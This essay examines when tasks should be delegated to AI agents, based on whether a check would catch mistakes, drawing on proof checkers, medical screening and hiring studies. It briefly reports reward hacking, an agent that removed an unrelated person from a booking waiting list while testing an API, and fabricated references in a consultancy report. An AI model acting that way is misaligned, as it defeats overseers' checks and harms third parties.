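# Which Tasks to Reserve for Humans When No Check Would Catch a Mistake

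## What a check is and why it matters for dividing work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Agents now do a good deal of skilled work, especially in software. The people who use them have to decide which tasks to hand over and which to reserve, meaning that a human keeps the task or the decision within it. The usual answer depends on whether anyone would notice the agent's mistake.

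Suppose a company has an agent rewrite an old program in a newer programming language, and the program comes with thousands of automated tests. A computer runs the tests on the new version, and each failure points to something the agent broke, so nobody has to read the code to find those mistakes. Suppose the company has also built a new AI system and must judge whether it is safe to release. An agent could write this assessment too, and it would probably read well. But there is no test suite for safety, so if the assessment is wrong, the company may find out only after the system causes damage.

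The port has a check and the safety judgement does not. A check is a process separate from whoever did the work that compares the result with a standard and can reject it. Computer scientists often call this a "verifier". An agent rereading its own draft is not a check, and neither is a manager who signs whatever arrives. The standard is firmest where there is a ground truth, which is a fact or agreed answer to compare the result with, such as the output of the old program or the answer key to an exam. An unchecked error is a mistake that no check finds before it does harm. A bridge collapse is not a check, because it reveals the engineer's mistake only once the harm is done.

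### Easy to check, hard to do

Some tasks take far less effort to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification. His standard example is sudoku, where the solver tries many candidates against the constraints, while the checker only has to look along the rows, columns and boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no asymmetry, because the obvious way to check the sum is to add the numbers again. Other tasks take more effort to check than to do. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a few seconds to propose but would take years to test for benefits to a population.

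People can change this asymmetry by doing work up front that makes every later check easy, such as compiling an answer key for a maths competition or writing thorough test cases for a programming problem. That preparation takes effort, and nobody has a similar shortcut for checking the diet.

Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", which he calls verifier's law. He breaks verifiability into five properties.

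1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check of one solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a system's many attempts and adjusts the system towards the good ones. The system learns more when the scores are fast, plentiful and accurate. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions to a single problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five properties. Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

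This claim is about what AI can learn, not what is safe to delegate. A task may be easy to check in training but not in use, or the reverse. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, points out that competition maths problems are easy to verify in training, where the answer key is at hand, but hardly verifiable without it. Checking a bare final answer to a new problem is then almost as hard as solving the problem. So a model can become very good at a task through checks that its eventual user does not have. A check that takes a fortnight is useless for scoring millions of training attempts but adequate for a single contract. The user also only needs to accept or reject the work, not rank it.

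A system trained against a check gets better at passing that check, but not always at the task itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the failure known as reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its reward signal to score well while defeating the designers' purpose. If a user then relies on the same kind of check, it may be least reliable where the system was trained most heavily against it.

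### The simple rule

The rule discussed here is to delegate tasks where a check would catch a mistake and reserve the rest for humans. Much of its popularity goes back to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, although he proposed something narrower. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, he argues, the best predictor is whether the job is verifiable, because a network can then practise it. Practice needs an environment that people can reset, that allows many attempts, and that rewards each one automatically. Willison (2025) reproduced the passage on 16 November 2025, and its closing line, "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify," spread widely.

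That is a forecast, and Karpathy's page doesn't advise people on what to keep. Others added that advice. For example, *How to Use Karpathy's Verifiability Framework to Decide What to Automate*, a guide from MindStudio, which sells an agent platform, gives "Karpathy's rule" as "automate what you can verify, keep what requires judgment", and has readers mark each task V or J.

Karpathy's later *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) adds that a model's strength at a task depends on verifiability and on how much attention the laboratories gave that task in training. He also describes an agent that, while building a payments feature for his menu app, matched Stripe purchases to Google accounts by email address. The code was plausible, but customers can use different addresses for the two, and a human had to insist on a persistent user ID. A test written on the same assumption as the code would have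 passed, even though software is supposed to be the checkable domain.

Practitioners seem to have arrived at something like the rule on their own. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work they could easily verify; one praised the company's model Claude for everything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They kept high-level design and matters of taste, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The engineers already said the boundary kept changing, and the models have improved a lot since. But *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, also found this division, with people typically making most of the decisions about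 what to do and Claude most of the decisions about how. Both studies describe what people chose to delegate and don't test the rule, and the engineers also delegated work that bored them.

The strictest version comes from Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind. Under their "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be precisely verified. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. This is sensible but not always sufficient, since every part of a program can pass its tests while the whole does something nobody wanted. Tomašev and his colleagues also acknowledge that errors may be discovered long after someone has marked a task complete.

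### What makes a check worth having

Whether a check would catch a mistake depends on several conditions. A check can exist without being a reason to delegate, so it helps to ask four questions about it.

A check's catch rate is the share of mistakes it finds before they do harm. Schoolchildren used to check sums by casting out nines, which compares the remainders after division by nine. This method finds about eight in nine random errors, but it never finds two swapped digits, however often the child repeats it. A check with a good overall catch rate can still miss every mistake of one kind, and it is worth very little if the worker usually makes that kind.

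A check is more useful when it is independent of the worker, because a checker who relies on the same information and assumptions as the worker will tend to miss the same mistakes. In the email-matching code, for example, anyone who believes that each person has one address will write both the bug and a test that fails to catch it.

Whether a check comes before the harm depends on the task as much as on the check. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending it, making a trade or deleting a database. A reviewer who reads emails on Friday can catch mistakes in unsent drafts, but she is too late to stop a mistake in an email that went out on Monday.

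If a check takes at least as much work as redoing the task, delegation saves nothing. Adding those 900-digit numbers a second time gives some extra confidence, but the person who does it has done the whole job themselves.

### A proof checker as a test case

Few checks do better on these four counts than Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A mathematician, a programmer or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the rules of logic. A proof about a program can cover every possible input, which a test suite can only sample. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean, got it through the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

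The kernel catches almost every invalid step, no matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. It gives a result before anyone builds on the theorem, and running it takes far less effort than finding the proof. If all skilled work could be checked this way, the simple rule would need little discussion.

The kernel can't determine whether a theorem says what its author intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explicitly separates that question from whether the theorem has a proof, which Lean does establish. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and writes the formal requirement "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof that it does will be valid. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and only a person who reads the requirement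 with its purpose in mind will notice the omission.

In a similar real case, the blogger kirancodes (2026) examined a Lean-verified program that handles ZIP files and found that a crafted 156-byte file could trigger a memory overflow. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the underlying code that the proofs assume is correct. A second bug, which the specification didn't address, let an attacker make the program unusable. The blogger concluded that both bugs lay outside what the proofs covered, as quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026).

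The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from a source that might cheat, which in the manual includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A trusted person first writes a "challenge" file with the exact statements to prove. The tool confirms that the submission proves those statements and no others, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it. The manual's remaining assumptions include that the challenge file contains no human error and that no bug affects all the kernels at once.

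Kernels can accept invalid proofs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes how, in 2026, Ramana Kumar produced an invalid refutation of the Collatz conjecture that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that Lean's kernel had omitted a check on certain arguments. A week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

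Independent checkers are still well worth having. Disagreement between two kernels is a sign that one of them has a bug, which is why Lean (2026) invites anyone to build and submit one. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, found and helped fix another flaw while verifying such a checker. The Collatz bug is no reason to doubt machine-checked proofs in general, because ordinary use would not have triggered it. It took code that passed a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the front end that would have caught the fault. The larger task left to people is reading the statement being proved. Lean saves them a great deal of work, since they no longer have to follow a proof that may run to thousands of lines, but they still have to understand the statement and the definitions behind it, which takes judgement.

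### Is checking really easier than producing?

The simple rule is attractive partly because many people assume that checking work is generally easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike states this principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. His example is that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real.

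In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth thinks the belief that checking is generally easier than producing rests on a selection effect. The intuition often comes from computer science, where many researchers believe that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than producing where checking is easy. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

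Several replies under the post object that the example compares two different jobs. The writer chooses a program and can choose an obvious one, while the checker has to cope with whatever arrives. One commenter makes this precise. Fix the problem, and suppose that some algorithm A finds a proof for every instance x that has one. A checker can then throw away the submitted proof and run A on x itself. With a free choice of what counts as a proof, then, checking never needs to be harder than producing, because redoing the work is always available as a check. (It is also the check that saves nothing.)

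Others say that the producer should be required to supply the evidence. For example, it is easy to make a semiprime, the product of two primes, by multiplying two large primes, but hard to recognise one from the number alone. If the maker supplies the two factors, the check is quick. In practice, this means refusing work that arrives in a form nobody can check. Websites do this when they accept simple formatted text from users and reject raw HTML, which might hide something harmful.

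For ordinary delegation this seems to me-free common sense, and Wentworth's example does not defeat it.

The person who delegates can send back work that is too obscure to judge and ask for a plainer version. Reviewers do the same with papers, and they can be useful without catching every flaw.

The dispute is harder to settle when someone needs to know that nothing is wrong. A defender of the post replies that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Checking is even harder if the producer is trying to fool the checker, who then has to search everywhere for a single hidden flaw. The optimists answer with Leike's point that a second AI system can look for the flaw, so a human only needs to confirm it. Another commenter asks what happens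 when the second system stops finding flaws. A human can confirm a bug that the system reports, but a search that finds none doesn't show that the code is sound unless there is some reason to trust the system.

The two sides also disagree about whether experience shows that flaws people cannot recognise are rare. If such flaws were common, people would still miss most of them, so never having seen one is weak evidence that they are rare. The reply is to look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and in areas where a ground truth exists. In computer security, someone whose argument nobody can follow can still prove it by breaking into a copy of the software, which hurts no one. But decisively disproving a claim such as "this AI system is safe to release" may require the harm that the check was supposed to prevent.

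## Why some mistakes are never caught

Some mistakes are never caught because the test itself may do the harm, as when an AI system is released to find out whether it is safe. Others are missed because the truth becomes known too late or for only one of the options, because nobody agrees on what counts as right, or because the check costs more than anyone will pay. More money or patience removes some of these obstacles but does little about the others.

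### The truth arrives late

A radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a screening mammogram and sends the woman home. If she has a tumour, nobody knows it that day, and she may find the lump herself fourteen months later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a normal mammogram and the next scheduled one an interval cancer. Houssami and Hunter's 2017 review, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, found that most two-yearly screening programmes had between 8 and 21 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, with more in the second year than in the first.

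When a cancer that a radiologist missed is later found as a lump, the woman has already lost the early treatment that screening was meant to give her, so the lump is not a check on the reading. The screening programme can still count such interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, to compare ways of reading mammograms. Researchers in Sweden tested AI this way. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to a system that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them spot cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

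That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not much worse, and it did. The result is good news for AI screening, but it came out nearly five years after the first women enrolled, and any hospital that wanted to use AI in the meantime had to decide without it.

### The truth appears for only one of the choices

Waiting doesn't help if nobody ever learns how the other option would have turned out. Suppose a company has an agent screen job applications. If the agent lets through a weak candidate, an interviewer or a manager will probably notice. If it rejects someone who would have been excellent, that person goes to work somewhere else and the company never finds out about the mistake. After a year, the company's records may show disappointing hires but no wrongly rejected applicants, so the agent will seem to err only by being too lenient.

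Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and the labels are selective because someone's earlier decision determined which cases got one. Their example is bail, where a court can only find out whether a defendant would return for trial if the judge releases him.

The problem makes it hard to compare an AI system with the people it might replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into it while advising a company that made small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. When the system would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment to look up. The company hoped to lend to more people, so it most needed to know about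 these refused applicants.

Lakkaraju and her co-authors propose one partial remedy, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since the court knows what they did next. The algorithm then picks out those it would have detained, until it is as strict as a harsher judge. The analyst can then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court with the harsher judge's record. This works only if the judges see similar defendants, and the analyst learns nothing about people whom even the lenient judge detained.

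A randomised trial does better, but it can give a company excellent evidence that AI advice helps its staff without showing whether the company should let the AI decide alone. D'Amour explains that if some loan officers get AI advice and others don't, the trial can measure exactly how much the advice changes the quality of their decisions. It can't do the same for an AI system that decides alone. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants there are 50 whom the officers would refuse and the system would accept. Anywhere from none to all 50 might have defaulted, so the trial gives only a range. Combining both arms of the trial narrows the range but doesn't reduce it to a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only ranges when the human decision-maker sees things that the records leave out.

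When a firm rejects an applicant without an interview, it doesn't learn whether it would have hired them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tried to get around this at a large American firm by estimating the outcomes for those applicants from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. By that estimate, the firm would hire about 10% of the applicants its recruiters chose to interview, against 32% of those chosen by a standard algorithm. The estimate would be wrong if the recruiters had spotted something that wasn't in the data. But the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better than those whom lenient ones let through, which suggests that the recruiters had no such insight. A weakness of the study is that being hired reflects the firm's own judgment of an applicant, and the researchers had performance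 ratings for only a small group.

Another employer can hire a rejected applicant and find out how good she is, but this check works less well if employers all use similar software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows applicants across employers that used models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got ten rejections. In an earlier study of 108 large firms, every employer rejected the same applicant about as often as one would expect if the firms decided independently, but this was not true of the employers that shared a vendor. If the vendor's models share a mistake about someone, fewer employers will ever see evidence against it.

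### How missed cases vanish from the error rate

Medical researchers call a closely related problem partial verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive get a definitive test, such as a biopsy, but most who test negative don't.

Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test for a disease, and 100 of them have it. The test flags 60 of those 100, along with 90 healthy people. Doctors then give the definitive test to everyone the first test flagged and to one in ten of the rest.

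| Screening result | People | Actually have the disease | Get the definitive test | Disease confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 150 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Negative | 850 | 40 | 85 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 235 | 64 |

The screening test missed 40 of the 100 cases, so its true miss rate is 40%. But the doctors know of only 64 cases, of which the test missed 4, so they measure a miss rate of about 6%. The other 36 missed cases don't appear in the calculation. If the doctors hadn't given the definitive test to anyone who screened negative, they would have measured a miss rate of zero, however bad the screening test was.

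If the doctors chose the 85 at random, they can correct the figure by multiplying the 4 by ten. But they are more likely to choose patients who look ill, and then the multiplication gives the wrong answer. Even if the choice is random, the correction depends on very few cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients, 40 of whom had a biopsy despite a normal scan. If two of those 40 biopsies find cancer, the corrected estimate is that the scan detects 77% of cancers. If only one does, the estimate rises to 87%, which is too large a change to depend on a single patient.

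This bias is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The table applies equally to office work. Suppose an agent reads contracts and passes the ones it finds doubtful to a lawyer. The lawyer sees 150 of 1,000 contracts and corrects the agent's mistakes in those. If nobody reads the other 850, the company will have no record of the agent clearing a contract with a bad clause. Managers might reasonably take that as a reason to give it more work, but the only way to know whether it misses bad clauses is to have someone read a random sample of the contracts it cleared.

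The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial followed nearly 19,000 men for seven years and offered all of them a biopsy at the end, whatever their earlier tests had shown. According to *Getting It Right*, more than half of the men with cancer in the placebo group had had normal blood tests and examinations throughout. Without the biopsies, nobody would have known how many cancers the tests had missed, though not all of these misses were harmful, because some prostate cancers grow slowly or not at all.

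### Nobody agrees on the standard

An interval cancer does not by itself show that the radiologist made a mistake, since the tumour may have been invisible on the earlier mammogram or may not have existed yet. To find out, programmes ask other radiologists to review the old image. Houssami and Hunter estimate that the first reader missed roughly 20–25% of interval cancers, while *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* gives a figure of about 35%. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, up to half of breast cancers in screened women leave some visible sign on earlier images, but these signs range from marks that look harmless to obvious tumours.

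Hindsight can distort estimates of how many mistakes were missed. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called more of the old images suspicious than reviewers who saw the same images among their routine work. So a hospital's estimate of how often its readers err, whether they are human or AI, will depend on whether the reviewers know which images came from interval cancers.

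The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, meaning that people make systematic errors when they judge whether the result is correct.

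A fuzzy task can still be easy to check, so fuzziness alone is not a reason to reserve a task for humans. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something in a picture a bus, for example, yet almost anyone can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains one. If an agent sorts a million photographs this way, a company can check its work by paying people to look at some of them. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same group, since people can judge it reliably without being able to state the rules.

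Nor does crisp mean that a check is at hand: a competition maths problem is still crisp without its answer key.

The important word in the definition of hard-to-supervise tasks is "systematically". If reviewers make unrelated mistakes, a company can ask five of them and go with the majority, but even fifty reviewers won't help if they all share the same wrong belief. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have approved a paper that assumed it existed. Physicists changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

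### The test would do the harm

Sometimes the standard for a mistake is clear and the result would show at once whether one had been made, but the only way to find out is to take the action that might cause harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was testing a booking system's programming interface to see what it could do. One of its tests removed another member, who had no connection to the agent or its user, from a waiting list. When the user asked the agent to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

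A test copy of the booking system, with invented members, would have given the same information without hurting anyone. Some tests have no safe substitute like this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is true of tests of advanced AI, because a developer can't safely put a system where it could do serious damage and watch what happens.

Many patients with negative results never get the definitive test, partly because it can be invasive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Doctors could have confirmed every result with angiography, which involves threading a tube into the patient's blood vessels, but only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had it. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Doctors are right to hesitate before doing an invasive procedure on people who are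 probably healthy, but this leaves them less sure how many clots the scan misses.

### The check costs too much

In other cases a good check exists, but nobody runs it because it would take too long. Suppose a company gets 2,000 applications for a handful of jobs. An interview would reveal much more than a CV does, but if each took an hour, interviewing everyone would take one person about a year. Recruiters skim CVs instead. Li and colleagues cite a study of hiring for software jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At that speed, one person can get through all 2,000 in about 17 hours.

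That is a sensible way to fill a few jobs, and nobody should expect a company to interview everyone. But people can easily forget that they decided not to check. A year later, they may take a lack of complaints about the screening to mean that it is accurate, even though nobody has checked.

### Does luck count as a check?

Some mistakes come to light even though no planned check catches them. Deloitte, a consulting firm, used a language model in producing a A$440,000 report for an Australian government department. After the report was published, an academic outside the firm discovered that it contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. On Reddit, a bot built on the language model GPT-3 answered questions for about a week, including some about suicide, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them. An engineer eventually identified it as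 a bot.

Both cases come from Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots. In 152 of the incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one of these, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login guard with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

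Publication could be considered a kind of check with an unknown catch rate, since it did eventually expose the mistakes in the Deloitte report. The academic who found them was independent of the firm and compared the references with a ground truth, which is more than many official reviewers do. A report that thousands of people might read is also more likely than an internal memo to reach someone who knows the subject.

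But we don't know how often mistakes are caught by luck. A department deciding whether to rely on a report can't count on a stranger happening to know the literature, and in these cases the mistakes were discovered only after people had relied on the work. The chance of a lucky catch therefore shouldn't count as a reason to delegate. Instead of relying on luck, an organisation can set up a check by inviting outsiders to review the work before release and paying them for the errors they find.

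The databases can't show how often luck fails to catch an error, either. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover only reported cases, so the counts leave out any error that nobody noticed. These errors are missing for much the same reason as the 36 patients in the table.

### What money and time can fix

Spending more helps most obviously when cost is the only obstacle to a check. The company with 2,000 applicants could interview more of them if the jobs mattered enough. Making checks cheaper would have the same effect.

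Money also helps when the truth appears for only one of the choices, if someone is willing to try the other choice on a few cases. Li and colleagues designed a second algorithm that favours applicants for whom its predictions are least certain, because interviewing them teaches the firm the most. They estimate that the firm would hire 27% of the people this algorithm picks, which is less than the 32% for the standard algorithm but well above the recruiters' 10%. The second algorithm would also raise the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9% to 24%, while the standard algorithm would cut it to 4%. Time alone helps less. A missed tumour will usually grow until someone finds it, but a company won't learn by waiting how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

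Some mistakes come to light with time, but too late for the people they harmed. Spending money can sometimes reveal them sooner. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial in which AI picked out women who had normal mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Among those who then had an MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. Money can also buy a more precise estimate of how often a method fails. England is spending £10 million on a trial of AI-assisted screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The results should help the health service choose a method, but they won't show whether any particular woman's normal result is correct.

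The lack of an agreed standard is much harder to fix this way. A hospital can pay a panel of radiologists to settle which old mammograms count as misread, but the panel's answers may be more consistent and still wrong. Sometimes somebody eventually thinks of an experiment that turns a matter of judgement into a matter of fact, as happened with the aether, but nobody can plan when that will happen.

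If the test itself would do the harm, waiting doesn't help, and spending more helps only if it pays for a realistic copy of the system to test on. Such a copy is cheap for a booking system but much harder to make for a new AI model. The developer would have to reproduce the situations in which the model could do serious damage, and judge whether the copy was realistic enough without being able to compare it with the real thing.

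## Weighing error rates, checks and stakes

Even when nobody can check a task, someone has to do it, and a human who works without a check makes mistakes that nobody catches either. So the lack of a check doesn't settle who should do the work. That depends on how often each of them errs, how many of the errors someone catches, how much damage the others do, and what the work and the checking cost. These combine into an expected loss, which is the average loss per task over many tasks:

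expected loss = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × damage per mistake + cost of working + cost of checking

The term "1 − catch rate" is the share of mistakes that get through. The task should go to whoever has the lower total.

### A worked example

Suppose a mistake costs a company $50,000. An experienced employee makes one in 3% of cases and an agent in 4%, but the agent does the work for $300 less per case. If no check would catch the mistakes, the employee's cost an average of $1,500 per case and the agent's cost $2,000. Delegating would add $500 of expected loss to save $300, so the company should leave the task with the employee.

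If a check catches 90% of the mistakes that either of them makes, the figures fall to $150 and $200. Delegating then adds $50 and still saves $300, so the company should delegate. The simple rule (delegate if a check would catch a mistake, otherwise keep the task) gives the right answer in both cases.

The rule gives the wrong answer if the agent errs only 2% of the time. The agent's unchecked mistakes then cost $1,000 per case, compared with $1,500 for the employee's. Because the agent's work also costs less, the company saves a total of $800 per case by delegating without a check.

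| Situation | Loss from employee's mistakes | Loss from agent's mistakes | Better choice, given the $300 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, agent errs 4% | $1,500 | $2,000 | Employee |
| Check catches 90%, agent errs 4% | $150 | $200 | Agent |
| Check catches 30%, agent errs 4% | $1,050 | $1,400 | Employee |
| No check, agent errs 2% | $1,500 | $1,000 | Agent |

The rule also fails when the check is weak. If a check catches only 30% of mistakes, delegating still adds $350 of expected loss, more than the $300 it saves, so the company should keep the task for a human. With these figures, the check has to catch at least 40% of mistakes to justify delegating. If a mistake cost less than $30,000, the agent's extra errors would cost less than that $300, and the company could delegate without any check.

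The example assumes that the check works equally well on both workers, which may be false. A review designed to find human mistakes might catch 90% of the employee's but only 70% of the agent's. The agent's remaining mistakes would then cost $600 per case against the employee's $150, and the company should reserve the task for the employee even though the check is fairly good.

### Finding the agent's error rate

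If nobody checks the agent's work, nobody has counted its mistakes, so the company has no basis for the 2% error rate in the formula.

A check that costs too much to run on every case may still be affordable for a sample. Suppose the company pays a specialist to redo 300 randomly chosen cases from scratch, and she finds no mistakes in the agent's work. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, it would complete 300 cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

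At $1,000 per case, this audit costs $300,000. An agent with a 1% error rate would save the company $1,300 per case compared with the employee, counting both the cheaper work and the avoided mistakes. The audit would therefore pay for itself after about 230 cases. That makes it well worth the money for a task that comes up every hour, but a company that does the task ten times a year would need about 23 years to recover the cost.

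A smaller audit might be enough, because the company only needs to know that the agent's error rate is below 3.6%, the point at which its extra mistakes would use up the $300. Eighty-two cases without a mistake would establish that with 95% confidence. But even a good agent would probably make a mistake in that many cases. One with a true error rate of 2% would have only about a one-in-five chance of making none. In 300 cases it would make six mistakes on average, and six in 300 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. A company willing to act on its best estimate would delegate at that point, but one that insists on 95% confidence would have to keep auditing.

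Audits are much less useful when a single mistake could be disastrous. If a mistake costs $50 million, an audit that bounds the error rate at 1% still allows an expected loss of $500,000 per case. To lower that bound to one in 100,000, auditors would have to check about 300,000 cases and find no mistakes.

All this assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake she sees. If she finds only half of them, 300 clean cases show only that the true rate is below about 2%. Real auditors may do worse. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. When the AI was wrong, people working alone noticed 36.7% of the time, and people with an AI assistant noticed 20.6% of the time. If the company's auditor did as well as the people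 working alone, 300 apparently clean cases would put the agent's error rate below about 2.7%, which is low enough to delegate the task. If she did only as well as the people with an assistant, the rate could be as high as 4.8%, which is too high to delegate it.

The researchers could measure those catch rates because every answer in the study had a known right verdict. Where there is no ground truth, nobody can measure how many mistakes the auditor misses, so a clean audit gives no upper bound on the agent's error rate. If a physicist who believed in the aether had audited 300 papers in 1880, he would have measured only how often their conclusions matched his beliefs. Auditing 3,000 would have measured that agreement more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown how many of the papers were wrong. The employee's 3% is equally doubtful here, because that error rate also has to be measured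 somehow.

### What checking costs

So far the check in the example has been free. Suppose instead that reviewing the employee's work costs $100 per case, because the reviewer can ask her what she did, while reviewing the agent's costs $400, because the reviewer has to reconstruct everything. Even with a 90% catch rate, delegating saves $300 of work but adds $300 of checking and $50 of expected loss, so the company is now $50 per case better off keeping the task with the employee.

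In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh calls the effort of checking AI output the verification burden. She compares AI to a fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice, so the reviewer gets few clues about where to look. An executive assistant told Feigh that she now sets aside time to check the itineraries and briefings AI drafts for her. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) likewise reports that checking offsets some of the time AI saves.

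Feigh also points out that people generally know when something they are making is finished, but "When to stop verification is less obvious" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). In principle, under the formula, a reviewer should stop when the next hour of checking would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. In the example with a 4% error rate, raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% saves $100 per case. That is worth one hour of a reviewer who costs $60 an hour, but not two. In practice, the reviewer won't know how much another hour would raise the catch rate.

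Checking AI's work may cancel the gain on a briefing that somebody must read line by line, but hardly reduce it on a program that comes with a thorough test suite. Wilkins's conclusion that AI is simply more trouble than it is worth therefore doesn't follow.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, and that this can leave other people to find and correct the errors. An employee who skips the check saves time, while a colleague or her employer bears the consequences of many of the mistakes.

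### When the worker decides how much to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. In the model, a worker either does a task herself or gives it to an AI and chooses how much effort to spend checking the result. Each extra bit of effort catches fewer additional errors. When she finds an error, she throws away the AI's answer and does the task herself.

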